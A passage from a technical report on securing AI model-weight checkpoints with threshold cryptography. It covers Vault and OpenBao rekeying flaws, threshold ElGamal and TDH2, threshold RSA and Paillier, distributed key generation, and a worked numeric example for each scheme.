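Another flaw, present before version 2.0.0, let anyone who could reach the Vault server start or cancel a rekeying without logging in. Vault allows only one rekeying at a time, and HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-08* (2026) warned that an attacker could keep the procedure permanently occupied. A thief who had copied one share could use this to stop the custodians from replacing it while the thief looked for two more. The flaw also affected the generation of root tokens.

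*Vault 2.0.0, 1.21.5, 1.20.10, 1.19.16 released!* (Foran, 2026) announces that both procedures now require a token as well as the shares. Custodians who have lost every way to log in can no longer create a root token with their shares alone, unless an administrator first changes a server setting.

### How OpenBao differs

OpenBao is an open-source fork of Vault that began after HashiCorp changed Vault's licence in 2023. It keeps Vault's Shamir-based unsealing and the option to encrypt shares with PGP. It also inherited most of the nine flaws that Cyata found. Cipherboy, commenting for the project in *Cracking the Vault*, put the number at eight and said OpenBao had already fixed the other, a certificate flaw.

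OpenBao closed the unauthenticated rekeying procedure differently. Under its *Deprecating Unauthenticated Rekey Endpoints*, the software refuses such requests by default from version 2.5.0, and *Deprecating Unauthenticated Generate Root Endpoints* does the same for requests to generate root tokens from version 2.5.3. Instead, one user whose token has "sudo" permission can create a root token without any shares. Such a user can also replace the root key directly, although OpenBao decided against allowing this for recovery keys because it would change who has to be trusted. With these defaults, OpenBao's custodians control less than Vault's, and a developer should give sudo permission to as few people as possible.

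The documentation for OpenBao's next version describes control groups, which would let a developer require approval for each request without buying Vault Enterprise. OpenBao doesn't notify the approvers, so the person who wants the weights has to contact them.

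## Threshold public-key decryption

With threshold decryption, no server has the wrapping key, whereas control groups in Vault and OpenBao run on a server that already has it. The five custodians hold shares of a private wrapping key, and the training cluster encrypts each data key with the matching public key. To open a checkpoint, three custodians each apply their share to the wrapped data key and return a partial decryption. A program called the combiner turns the three partial decryptions into the data key.

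*Threshold cryptosystems* (Desmedt and Frankel, 1990) presents a practical scheme of this kind. Desmedt and Frankel objected to reassembling a private key because whoever receives the shares may keep the key, and a public key is harder to replace than a symmetric one. Their method lets the custodians use the same key repeatedly without reassembling it.

### ElGamal with five custodians

Desmedt and Frankel adapted ElGamal encryption, which hides a message behind a mask that both the sender and the owner of the private key can compute. The example uses the powers of 2 modulo 23 again, with the private key 7, the public key 2⁷ = 13 and the shares 4, 7, 5, 9 and 8. To encrypt the message 3, the cluster takes these steps:

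1. It draws a random exponent, say 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16.
2. It raises the public key to the same exponent to get the mask, 13⁴ = 18.
3. It multiplies the message by the mask, and 3 × 18 = 54 leaves 8 modulo 23.
4. It stores the ciphertext (16, 8) and erases the exponent and the mask.

Someone with the whole private key could compute 16⁷, which is also 18 because both numbers equal 2^(4 × 7). The custodians get the same mask without the whole key:

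| Custodian | Share | Partial decryption | Lagrange coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16⁴ = 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 16⁷ = 18 | −3 |
| 3 | 5 | 16⁵ = 6 | 1 |

Working modulo 23, the combiner uses the coefficients as exponents and computes the mask, 9³ × 18⁻³ × 6¹ = 18. It then divides 8 by 18 to get the message, 3. Custodian 2's result equals the mask only because their share happens to equal the private key. Custodians 2, 4 and 5 would return 18, 8 and 12, which also combine to 18 using their coefficients 7, 6 and 10.

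The difficulty of computing discrete logarithms again protects the shares. Finding the mask from only the public numbers 16 and 13 means solving the computational Diffie–Hellman problem, which is to find 2^(ab) from 2^a and 2^b. In suitable groups, the only known way to solve it is to compute a discrete logarithm.

The base must have prime order so that the divisions in the coefficients are always possible. The powers of 5 modulo 23 run through all 22 nonzero numbers, so their exponents follow arithmetic modulo 22, where division by 2 is impossible. Desmedt and Frankel first avoided this problem by working in a field of 2^1279 elements, where the number of nonzero elements, 2^1279 − 1, is prime. René Peralta suggested the simpler solution of using a base of prime order, like the 2 in the example.

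### Proving that a partial decryption is correct

Suppose custodian 3 returns 16 instead of 6. The combiner then gets the mask 2 and the message 4. The GCM tag check fails, but, as with a false share, the failure doesn't show which custodian lied.

The remedy is the proof that Schoenmakers' dealer attaches to encrypted shares, which David Chaum and Torben Pedersen published in 1992. Each custodian has a public verification key, which is 2 raised to their share. Anyone can compute it from Feldman's commitments, and custodian 3's is 2⁵ = 9. Custodian 3 has to show that the exponent that turns 2 into 9 also turns 16 into 6:

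1. Custodian 3 draws a random number, say 3, and computes 2³ = 8 and 16³ = 2.
2. A hash of the public values supplies a challenge, say 4.
3. Custodian 3 sends the response 3 + 4 × 5 = 23, which is 1 modulo 11.
4. The combiner checks that 2¹ = 8 × 9⁴ and 16¹ = 2 × 6⁴ modulo 23.

Both equations hold. With the false answer 16 in place of 6, the right-hand side of the last equation would be 18. A false answer has at most one chance in 11 of passing here, and about one in 2^256 in a group of realistic size.

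A custodian must use a new random number for each proof. If custodian 3 reused the random number 3 and the next challenge were 6, the response would be 33, which is 0 modulo 11. Anyone could then compute custodian 3's share as (1 − 0)/(4 − 6), which is 5 modulo 11.

With these proofs, the combiner can discard false answers and use any three that pass, so two of the five custodians can lie without stopping the decryption.

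### Ciphertexts in disguise

Plain threshold ElGamal has a weakness even when every partial decryption is correct. Suppose an engineer is allowed to open a harmless checkpoint but wants to open a restricted one, and has copied the restricted checkpoint's wrapped data key, (16, 8). The custodians would refuse to decrypt it, so the engineer disguises it.

The engineer multiplies 16 by 2 and 8 by the public key, 13, to get (9, 12), another encryption of 3 with the random exponent 5 instead of 4. The engineer then doubles the 12 to get (9, 1) and submits this as the harmless checkpoint's encrypted key. Three honest custodians answer correctly, and the combiner gets 6, which the engineer halves to recover the restricted key, 3.

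Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack. In ordinary public-key systems, the recipient's software often prevents it by decrypting the message internally, checking a hash or some padding, and reporting only an error if the check fails. Shoup and Gennaro (2001), in *Securing Threshold Cryptosystems against Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, explain why this check comes too late when several parties decrypt. Nobody can run it until someone combines the partial decryptions, and by then an attacker who sees them already has the result. A label hidden inside the message, such as the checkpoint's name, fails for the same reason. Each custodian must therefore be able to check a ciphertext using only public information before returning a partial decryption.

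An obvious way to do this is for the cluster to attach a proof that it knows the random exponent. Shoup and Gennaro found that the usual security proof fails for this scheme, although several cryptographers had claimed it was secure. To extract the exponent, the security proof has to rewind the attacker and run it again with a different challenge. If the attacker builds each ciphertext from the previous ones and submits them in reverse order, the number of steps doubles with every ciphertext, so 100 of them would take about 2^100 steps. Shoup and Gennaro found no actual attack on the scheme and left its security as an open question.

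### TDH2

Their own solution, TDH2, adds one more number to the ciphertext. Everyone agrees on a second base, here 3. To wrap a data key, the cluster proceeds as follows:

1. It draws the random exponent 4, hashes the mask 13⁴ = 18, and XORs the hash with the data key.
2. It raises both bases to the same exponent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 and 3⁴ = 12.
3. It draws another random exponent, say 3, and computes 2³ = 8 and 3³ = 4.
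4. It hashes the masked data key, a label and those four numbers to get a challenge, say 6.
5. It computes the response 3 + 6 × 4 = 27, which is 5 modulo 11.

The ciphertext consists of the masked data key, the label and the numbers 16, 12, 6 and 5. A custodian computes 2⁵ ÷ 16⁶ = 8 and 3⁵ ÷ 12⁶ = 4, repeats the hash, and answers only if the result is 6. The answer is the same partial decryption as before, with its proof of correctness.

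The check is again a Chaum–Pedersen proof, which shows that 16 and 12 were computed with the same exponent. If the engineer changes the masked key, the label or the 16, the hash no longer matches. To make a new proof for a disguised ciphertext, the engineer would need the random exponent, which the cluster has erased. The engineer can still encrypt a new message under a misleading label, but that message can contain only a key the engineer already knows.

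Shoup and Gennaro proved that an attacker who controls two of the five custodians, and can have any other ciphertexts decrypted, learns nothing about the target. The proof assumes that the attacker picks the two custodians in advance and that the hash behaves like a random function. It also assumes that the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, meaning that nobody can tell whether 18 is the mask that belongs to 16 and 13 or a random member of the group. A related scheme, TDH1, requires only the computational version of the problem to be hard, but it is slower. In both schemes, any two sets of valid partial decryptions give the same data key, except with negligible probability.

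The second base could serve as a back door. In the example, 3 equals 13⁹. Anyone who knows the exponent 9 can recover the mask from the 12 in the ciphertext by computing 12^(1/9) = 12⁵ = 18. Shoup and Gennaro use this trick in their security proof, where a simulated system has to answer requests without the private key. In a real system, a person who secretly chose the second base as a known power of the public key could open every checkpoint without any custodian's help. The developer can prevent this by deriving the base from a hash of a public phrase, so that nobody knows the exponent.

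On a 256-bit elliptic curve, a wrapped data key takes about 160 bytes plus the label, and a partial decryption takes about 100 bytes. The custodians don't have to talk to one another or be online at the same time. Each reads the label and decides separately whether to answer.

Cryptographers still disagree about what a threshold encryption scheme should guarantee. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) compared the definitions in use and disputed the common belief that a proof against the largest tolerable number of corrupt holders also covers smaller numbers. A developer should therefore check which cases a scheme's proof covers.

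### Who sees the data key

The combiner sees the data key. Anyone else who has the ciphertext and three partial decryptions of it can also compute the key, since combining them requires no secret. Partial decryptions don't expire, so if a mail server or debugging log keeps three for the same ciphertext, a thief who finds them years later can decrypt that checkpoint.

To prevent this, each custodian can encrypt their answer to the machine that will load the weights, as they would encrypt a share to a TEE. The combiner then runs inside that machine. Encrypting the answers also stops two dishonest custodians from computing the data key themselves after overhearing one honest colleague's answer to an approved request.

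Shoup and Gennaro suggest that the label could contain the recipient's public key, so that the custodians send the result only to that recipient. This works when the recipient is known at encryption, but an archived checkpoint may be opened years later on a machine that doesn't exist when the cluster encrypts it. The decryption request then has to name the machine, and the custodians should confirm its key through a separate channel, because an attacker who substitutes their own key would receive everything the custodians send.

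Three colluding custodians can decrypt any checkpoint whose wrapped key they can get, without leaving a record on any server. Desmedt and Frankel feared that the temptation to collude could be "irresistible" for share holders who know each other. They proposed that the holders use pseudonyms and send their results through untraceable channels. That makes collusion harder to arrange, but a developer would also have more trouble finding out which custodians approved a request.

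### RSA and the secret group order

Many companies already use RSA keys and may prefer to split one of those. An RSA public key consists of a modulus N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. The cluster encrypts a message m as m^e modulo N, and raising this ciphertext to the private exponent d modulo N recovers m. It seems each custodian could raise the ciphertext to their own share of d, as with ElGamal.

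Desmedt and Frankel tried this and failed. Arithmetic on the exponents is modulo a number that depends on the secret primes, and anyone who knows this number can compute d. The custodians therefore must not know it, and without it they cannot carry out the divisions in the Lagrange coefficients. The number is also even, so someone who knew it still could not divide by 2, the difference between the numbers of custodians 2 and 4.

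Shoup (2000) avoided the divisions by multiplying every coefficient by n!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. With five custodians, n! is 120, so the coefficients for custodians 2, 4 and 5 change from 10/3, −5 and 8/3 to 400, −600 and 320. Whole numbers can be used as exponents whatever the secret number is.

The combiner now gets m^120 instead of m. It can use the ciphertext, m^e, to recover m if e and 120 have no common divisor greater than 1. With e = 7, for example, 17 × 7 = 119, so dividing m^120 by the 17th power of the ciphertext leaves m. Shoup therefore requires e to be a prime larger than the number of holders. The usual choice of 65,537 meets this condition for any realistic group of holders. His full scheme uses a larger exponent than 120 to support its correctness proofs, but the combiner recovers m in the same way.

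Shoup designed the method for signatures, which also raise a number to the power d. Each holder sends a single message not much longer than the modulus, whereas in earlier schemes the messages grew with the number of holders. The setup is more demanding because it needs two primes of a special form and a trusted dealer. *Efficient Threshold RSA Signatures with General Moduli* explains that the dealer was needed because nobody then knew an efficient way for the holders to generate a modulus from such primes themselves. *Practical Threshold RSA Signatures Without a Trusted Dealer* (Koprowski and Damgård, 2000) removed both requirements.

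Padding is the main problem with using RSA for threshold decryption. An attacker can double an RSA message by multiplying the ciphertext by 2^e, much as the engineer disguised an ElGamal ciphertext. Standard RSA encryption prevents this by adding structured padding to the message, which the recipient checks after decrypting. In the threshold version, that check again comes after the partial decryptions have been released. In 2001, Shoup and Gennaro listed a practical threshold RSA system with proven chosen-ciphertext security as an open problem.

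A workaround is possible for model weights because one known cluster encrypts all the data keys. The cluster can sign each wrapped key together with its label, and the custodians answer only if the signature is valid. This is less robust than TDH2 because a thief who steals the signing key can disguise old wrapped keys and sign them. TDH2 would still reject these disguised keys.

Threshold RSA lets the sender use ordinary RSA software. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, ask for methods that are interchangeable with an existing algorithm in this way. Of the public-key encryption methods that NIST already specifies, the call covers threshold decryption for RSA and for K-PKE, the encryption step inside the post-quantum standard ML-KEM. ElGamal would fall into the call's other class, for methods that NIST does not specify.

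### Paillier and encrypted sums

Paillier encryption also uses a product of two secret primes, but it lets anyone add encrypted numbers. The sender encrypts m as (1 + N)^m × r^N modulo N², where r is random. With the tiny modulus N = 15, 3 can encrypt to 53 and 4 to 223. Their product modulo 225 is 119. The owner of the primes, 3 and 5, computes the secret exponent 2 × 4 = 8 and raises 119 to that power modulo 225 to get 166 = 1 + 15 × 11. Dividing 11 by 8 modulo 15 gives 7, the sum of the two messages.

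This suits elections, because officials can multiply all the encrypted ballots and decrypt only the total, without opening any individual vote. But whoever has the private key could still open each ballot separately. In *Sharing Decryption in the Context of Voting or Lotteries*, Fouque, Poupard and Stern therefore divided the key among several parties by adapting Shoup's RSA method. The factor n! is easier to remove here, because the combiner gets the message multiplied by a known factor modulo N and can divide by that factor. Baudron, Fouque and colleagues (2001) used Paillier encryption to build an election scheme for several candidates that protects against a coalition of malicious authorities. According to *Tiresias*, by Friedman, Marmor and colleagues, threshold Paillier now has uses ranging from voting to general computation on private data.

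Jurik and Damgård (2003), in *A Length-Flexible Threshold Cryptosystem with Applications*, extended the method to messages of any length while keeping the public key and the shares a fixed size. This is useful for large encrypted tallies, but a data key is only 32 bytes long.

Being able to add encrypted values doesn't help with data keys either, since the sum of two AES keys decrypts nothing. Anyone could also add 1 to an encrypted data key and submit the result as a different ciphertext, so the custodians would need another way to recognise disguised requests for the same key.

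### Choosing among the three

| | ElGamal with TDH2 | RSA | Paillier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | Decisional Diffie–Hellman | Finding m from m^e without d | Telling N-th powers modulo N² from other numbers |
| Setup | Shared random exponent in a public group | Two secret primes and a shared exponent | Two secret primes and a shared exponent |
| Message size | Any length, since a hash supplies the mask | Shorter than the modulus (384 bytes for a 3,072-bit key) | Up to the modulus, or any length in the extended version |
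| Check before answering | Part of the ciphertext | Separate signature | Separate signature or proof |
| Rounds | One message from each custodian | One message from each custodian | One message from each custodian |

All three schemes can carry a 32-byte data key in one round, so the choice depends on how the key is created and how the custodians check requests. TDH2 is the best fit for new archives because the custodians can create its key more easily without a dealer and can check each request before answering. RSA makes sense mainly when existing equipment can encrypt only with RSA. A large quantum computer would break all three.

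### An election that nobody could count

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, could not decrypt the result of its election because one of the three trustees, Moti Yung, had lost his private key. Members had voted from October 17 to November 16 to fill seven posts, using an online system called Helios. Decrypting the total required partial decryptions from all three trustees, and the other two uploaded theirs.

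According to heise online's *WTF*, each Helios trustee generates a separate key pair. This works like additive sharing. If the trustees draw the private keys 3, 10 and 5, their public keys are 8, 12 and 9. The product of these public keys is 13 modulo 23, which is the public key for the sum of the private keys, 7 modulo 11. No one ever holds the combined private key 7, but if the trustee with private key 5 loses it, no one can replace it.

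The IACR had chosen this arrangement so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. It called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in its announcement, which Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. The IACR held the election again from November 21 to December 20 (IACR, 2025). Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The IACR also adopted written procedures for trustees and a 2-of-3 threshold.

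If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing their key, requiring all three keys gives a 14.3% chance of losing the result. Requiring any two lowers this to 0.7%. But if each key also has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief can decrypt the votes rises from 0.01% to 0.7%, and two trustees can now collude to decrypt them. In the comments on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025), reader Clive Robinson argued for a 3-of-5 threshold, which would still protect against two colluding trustees and would also survive the loss of two keys.

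Discovering a lost share early is more important for a developer than for the IACR, which could ask its members to vote again. A developer who loses the key to the only copy of a checkpoint would have to repeat the training run. Threshold decryption makes it easy to test for lost shares. Every few months, the developer can encrypt a meaningless number to the shared public key and ask all five custodians for partial decryptions. A partial decryption with a valid correctness proof shows that the custodian still has a working share. Unlike a trial unsealing of Vault, the test doesn't put the key or any of the shares on a shared machine.

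## Generating a shared key without a trusted dealer

The IACR's trustees needed no dealer because each generated their own private key, but they also had no threshold, so one lost key prevented the votes from being counted. Shamir's scheme provides a threshold but needs a dealer who knows the whole key. Distributed key generation (DKG) provides a threshold without a dealer. The custodians jointly create a public wrapping key, and each receives a share of the matching private key, which nobody has ever held in full.

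No later step can undo the risk that a dealer creates. Copying a 32-byte key leaves no trace on the original, so the dealer cannot prove that no copy exists. Verifiable secret sharing shows only that the five shares are consistent with each other, and a test decryption shows only that they open the checkpoint. Even an honest dealer may not know that malware or a backup has kept a copy. If a copy has a 5% chance of leaking from the dealer's machine, a thief's total chance of getting the key is 5.1%, compared with 0.12% from the custodians' shares alone.

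The developer can run the dealer program on an offline machine in front of witnesses and destroy the machine afterwards. That makes a leak less likely, but the witnesses cannot see what the program does with the key.

### Pedersen's protocol

In the protocol that Pedersen (1991) described in *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party*, every custodian deals shares of a random number, and the private key is the sum of these numbers. With the powers of 2 modulo 23 and a 3-of-5 threshold, it works like this:

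1. Each custodian draws a random number from 0 to 10, raises 2 to that number, and publishes a commitment to the result.
2. When all five commitments are public, the custodians open them. The product of the opened values is the public key.
3. Each custodian splits their number with Feldman's scheme and sends every other custodian a signed share.
4. Each custodian checks the shares they receive against the dealers' published values.
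5. Each custodian adds up these shares and the one they kept for themselves. The sum is their share of the private key.

The commitments in step 1 stop the last custodian from waiting for the other four values and then trying numbers until the public key has a pattern they want.

In Pedersen's version, a custodian who receives a false share publishes it with the sender's signature, and the protocol stops. Later versions use complaint rules like those described earlier, exclude the cheater's contribution and continue. Suppose custodians 4 and 5 deal false shares and the others exclude their contributions. The numbers 2, 1 and 4 remain, and the custodians hold these shares modulo 11:

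| Dealer | Polynomial | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian 1 | 2 + 4x + x² | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Custodian 2 | 1 + 6x + 5x² | 1 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Custodian 3 | 4 + 6x + 8x² | 7 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 7 + 5x + 3x² | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 8 |

The sums are the same shares of 7 as before, although nobody has added 2, 1 and 4. The public key is 2² × 2¹ × 2⁴ = 4 × 2 × 16 = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. Multiplying the dealers' other commitments in the same way gives 9 and 8, so anyone can compute the verification keys used to check partial decryptions.

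Custodians 4 and 5 still have valid shares because the honest dealers sent shares to them too. Excluding them only removes their influence on the key. A developer who discovers two cheaters among five custodians should replace them and start again.

Three contributions were enough in this example, but all five custodians need to deal because if only three did and the group excluded two of them, the remaining dealer would know the whole private key. Pedersen assumes an honest majority, with at least 2t − 1 participants for a threshold of t, and requires at least that many dealers. He proved that a group of custodians smaller than the threshold could have produced convincing imitations of the published values on its own, so those values don't help it find another custodian's number.

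At the end, every custodian signs the public key, and a certification centre checks the signatures and issues a certificate. The centre learns no secrets, but its check matters because an intruder who replaces the public key on the training cluster with their own can open every new checkpoint without any custodian.

### How an attacker can influence the key

Many researchers used Pedersen's protocol before Rosario Gennaro, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Tal Rabin showed in 1999 that a few dishonest custodians could bias the key. Their attack works because the custodians see the public values before they decide whose contributions count.

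Suppose instead that custodians 4 and 5 are dishonest but are not excluded at once, and they contribute 6 and 3. They want an even public key, which ends in 0 in binary. Custodian 5 deliberately sends false shares to custodians 1 and 2, who complain. Automatic exclusion takes three complaints, so custodian 5 can stay in by publishing correct shares.

The two attackers now compare the public key with and without custodian 5's contribution. With it, the private key is 2 + 1 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 16, or 5 modulo 11, and the public key is 2⁵ = 9, which is odd. Without it, the public key is 2² = 4, which is even. Custodian 4 therefore makes a third complaint, and the group excludes custodian 5.

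In a group of realistic size, about half the public keys are even. The attackers keep the first key if it is even, and otherwise switch to a second key, which is even half the time. Their chance of an even key rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. If both attackers prepare to be excluded, they can choose among four keys, and the chance rises to 15/16. The initial commitments fix what each participant contributes, but they don't prevent the attackers from changing who is included.

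Choosing among four keys doesn't reveal the private key. If one random key in a billion were weak, the attackers could raise the chance of getting a weak key to at most four in a billion. More seriously, security proofs for encryption schemes usually assume a uniformly random key, so they no longer apply directly.

Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007), in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, the journal version of the work with Rabin, give a repair that settles the contributions before anyone can see the public key:

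1. The custodians share their numbers with Pedersen's masked commitments, which reveal nothing about the numbers. They deal with all complaints and fix the list of included dealers.
2. Only then do the included dealers publish Feldman's commitments to the same polynomials, from which everyone computes the public key.

If custodian 5 refuses to take part in the second phase, three honest custodians combine the shares they received from custodian 5, recover its contribution, the number 3, and include it themselves. Dropping out therefore no longer changes the key. The repair needs an honest majority and an extra round of broadcast messages.

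Gennaro and colleagues also found that the simpler protocol is good enough for some schemes whose security rests on the discrete logarithm problem, including a threshold version of Schnorr signatures. The proof gives a weaker guarantee for the same group size, so designers may need a larger group. The proof also doesn't directly cover TDH2, which relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem. For five custodians who create a wrapping key once, the repaired protocol is the safer choice because an extra round adds very little work.

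### RSA and Paillier need hidden primes

An ElGamal private key can be any random number, so the custodians can each pick a random number and use the sum as the key. RSA and Paillier need a modulus made from two secret primes, so the custodians have to generate the primes together without any of them learning either one.

Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin published the first efficient method in 1997:

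1. Each custodian draws two secret numbers. The sum of all the first numbers is the candidate p, and the sum of all the second numbers is the candidate q.
2. The custodians multiply p by q using Shamir shares, which takes all five of them in a 3-of-5 sharing, and publish only the product N.
3. They jointly test whether N is the product of two primes. If it isn't, they start again.

In a small example with three custodians, p = 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 and q = 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, so N = 77. Custodian 1's numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and everyone else's are multiples of 4, so p and q also leave a remainder of 3. The test uses (p − 1)(q − 1), which equals N + 1 − p − q, or 60 here. If p and q are prime, raising a suitable base to the power (p − 1)(q − 1)/4 gives 1 or −1 modulo N. Anyone can find a suitable base using only N.

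The custodians can run the test because the exponent 15 splits into parts, and each custodian can compute one part alone. Custodian 1 uses (78 − 3 − 3)/4 = 18, custodian 2 uses (4 + 4)/4 = 2, and custodian 3 uses (0 + 4)/4 = 1. With the base 6, they publish 6¹⁸ = 15, 6² = 36 and 6¹ = 6 modulo 77. The product of the last two is 216, which equals 62, or −15, modulo 77. This matches custodian 1's value apart from the sign, so 77 passes.

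A bad modulus passes the test with probability at most one half, so the custodians repeat the test with new bases. Forty repetitions reduce the chance of error to about one in a trillion.

The custodians also need shares of the private exponent. With the public exponent 7, they reveal only the remainder of 60 divided by 7, which is 4, and from this anyone can work out that 5 × 60 + 1 is divisible by 7. The private exponent is 301/7 = 43, and 7 × 43 leaves 1 when divided by 60. Each custodian multiplies their part of the 60 by 5 and divides it by 7, and the group corrects the small rounding error by trial. The custodians can then share these parts among themselves to get a threshold.

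Most of the work goes into finding a suitable pair of numbers, because only about one in 126,000 pairs of random odd 1,024-bit numbers consists of two primes. In *Multiparty Generation of an RSA Modulus*, Chen, Cohen and colleagues combine drawing the numbers with a sieve that rules out small factors. If no prime below 1,000 divides either number, about one pair in 3,300 consists of two primes. Their protocol is secure against any group of colluding participants and removes a leak in an earlier method for two parties.

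In *Diogenes*, Hazay, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran a related protocol with up to 4,000 parties. A thousand parties generated a 2,048-bit modulus in under 4 minutes when everyone followed the rules, and in 22 minutes with proofs that protect against cheaters. If the protocol stops, the proofs identify a party that deviated. An untrusted coordinator handles the public messages, so each party's communication grows only slowly with the size of the group. But *Improved Distributed RSA Key Generation Using the Miller-Rabin Test* (Burkhardt, Damgård and colleagues) reports that optimisations for this setting led to attacks on real systems.

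Burkhardt and colleagues replace the Boneh–Franklin test with one that examines p and q separately without revealing them. For large random numbers, the new test is so unlikely to accept a composite that one run is enough. With five parties, an honest majority and a 3,072-bit modulus, it took 140 milliseconds, compared with 1,091 for the repeated Boneh–Franklin test. Without an honest majority, multiplying secret numbers is much slower, and the new test took three parties 5.6 seconds, compared with 1.3 for Boneh–Franklin. These times cover testing one candidate, not the whole search, and assume that nobody cheats.

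Five custodians could clearly generate an RSA key this way, but the software is much more complicated than adding shares.

### Late messages and missing custodians

Most of these protocols run in synchronous rounds, so every message must arrive by a known deadline. They also need a broadcast channel, which five custodians can approximate by comparing a hash of all the published values over the phone.

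Deadlines can be dangerous if the protocol excludes the contributions of custodians who miss them. Suppose an attacker controls two custodians and can delay messages from the other three. If the protocol excludes all three honest contributions, the attacker knows the whole private key. The custodians should therefore set generous deadlines, such as a day per round, and refuse to sign a public key if anyone's contribution is missing.

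But the stricter rule lets one custodian block key generation. In a 2023 talk for NIST, Jonathan Katz observed that most synchronous protocols already have this weakness, and proposed a two-round protocol that finishes as long as most parties are honest. An attacker who sees the public key early can also bring back the bias by making runs fail until a key they prefer comes up. With five known custodians, the developer can investigate after the first failure.

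Asynchronous protocols have no deadlines, so a slow custodian cannot be mistaken for a dishonest one, but they require that fewer than a third of the participants be corrupt. If two of five custodians are corrupt, the group can wait for only three answers, because the other two may never arrive. The missing answers might be from honest but slow custodians, in which case two of the three received could be false. A group of five can therefore tolerate only one corrupt participant during asynchronous key generation, although it can still set the decryption threshold at three. Tolerating two requires seven custodians, who can wait for five answers, of which at least three are honest.

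The participants also have to agree on whose contributions to add, because shares of different sums can't be combined. *Reaching Consensus for Asynchronous Distributed Key Generation* (Abraham, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2021) reduced the communication from roughly n⁴ to n³ for n participants, and made the expected number of rounds constant instead of growing with n. *Quadratic Asynchronous DKG from Plain Setup* (Abraham, Bacho and Stern, 2026) reached n² with a constant number of rounds, and each participant has to post only one short public key in advance. Going from n³ to n² reduces communication by a factor of up to 256 with 256 participants, but the reduction is too small to matter with five.

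Custodians can also use a blockchain to agree on the list of contributions. Kate, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Distributed Key Generation for Blockchains*, use one to tolerate corruption of up to half the participants without relying on deadlines among them. Their protocol took about 6.5 seconds with 256 participants under good conditions. But the custodians must also trust the blockchain's agreement mechanism, which would be a strange thing for a developer with five known custodians to depend on.

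### Newer protocols

For a small group, recent protocols are more useful for their security and flexibility than for their speed. *Adaptive Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Cryptosystems* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2026) presents two protocols, called Janus, that stay secure even if an attacker corrupts most participants and chooses which ones during the protocol. One version creates an unbiased key in two rounds. The other needs only one round but lets an attacker add a number to the private key. If a participant misbehaves, the others get a 259-byte proof that anyone can check. Sixteen machines on several continents generated a key in 310 milliseconds.

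Janus also hides the public value that corresponds to each share. Most protocols, including Pedersen's, publish these values, but Baecker and colleagues warn that doing so can undermine the security of threshold signatures against attackers who choose which participants to corrupt while the protocol is running.

*Chainlink DKG* separates the group that creates a key from the group that receives its shares. Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2026) designed it to create new keys and to transfer existing ones to a new group. A developer could have five online servers in different organisations contribute the random numbers, while the custodians receive their shares on devices that are otherwise offline. Enough colluding servers could work out the key, so its safety depends on both groups.

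Of the 60 previews that NIST lists for its threshold cryptography call, 11 cover key generation for schemes that NIST already specifies. TORTL is the only one of the 11 devoted entirely to key generation. Its team revised the preview on October 19, 2026, and says patents may apply. TORTL covers elliptic-curve and lattice keys.

### Why lattice keys don't simply add up

The sum of the custodians' numbers modulo 11 is uniformly random if at least one number is uniformly random and independent of the others. Lattice schemes such as ML-DSA, the US post-quantum signature standard, do not have this advantage because their private keys consist of many small numbers, each between −4 and 4 at ML-DSA's middle security level.

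If five custodians each draw a number from −4 to 4, the sum can be as large as 20, which the standard doesn't allow. Drawing from a smaller range can keep the sum within the limits, but the standard also requires all nine values to be equally likely. If four custodians each draw −1, 0 or 1, the sum is 0 in 19 cases out of 81 and 4 in only one. To get a standard key, the custodians have to create shared numbers with exactly the required distribution, which takes a more complicated joint computation.

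*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) produces standard ML-DSA keys and signatures that existing software accepts. It specifies key generation using a component of Quorus, another preview in the NIST call, and sketches its security proof. The version without special hardware needs an honest majority. *TALUS* shows that sums also cause problems in signing, where each signature contains a random mask. If this mask is a sum of the participants' contributions, an attacker can recover the private key after about 2³⁰ signatures at the middle security level. *TALUS* therefore requires a new key after roughly 16,000 signatures.

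A shared ML-DSA key cannot decrypt anything, but the developer could use it to sign the hash of each checkpoint, so that no single employee could approve altered weights. At one signature an hour, 16,000 signatures would last almost two years.

### Symmetric keys

The custodians can create a symmetric key more easily than any public-key pair. Each custodian draws 32 random bytes and splits them with Shamir's scheme, using the hash-based checks described earlier. Each then XORs the shares they receive. The result is a 3-of-5 sharing of a 256-bit AES key that nobody has seen.

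Using that key is harder because it has no public half. To encrypt the first data key, the custodians must either reassemble the AES key on one machine or compute AES jointly on their shares. If they reassemble it, that machine knows the whole key, just as a dealer would, so generating it jointly achieved little. The same problem would recur at every checkpoint. With a jointly generated ElGamal key, the training cluster needs only the public half.

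Generating the wrapping key jointly doesn't protect the training cluster, which still handles each data key and the plaintext weights while it encrypts a checkpoint.

Distributed key generation also can't secure a key that a dealer has already created. If the custodians reshare an old wrapping key, any copy the dealer kept still works. The developer needs to create a new wrapping key. As with any key replacement, this doesn't stop someone who has already copied the old key and the wrapped data keys from unwrapping those data keys.

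### What the custodians still have to trust

Without a dealer, the custodians depend more on their own software. If all five run the same program from the same supplier, a malicious update can leak all five shares. The program could also generate random numbers that its author can predict, which would give the author the key without any further access to the custodians' machines.

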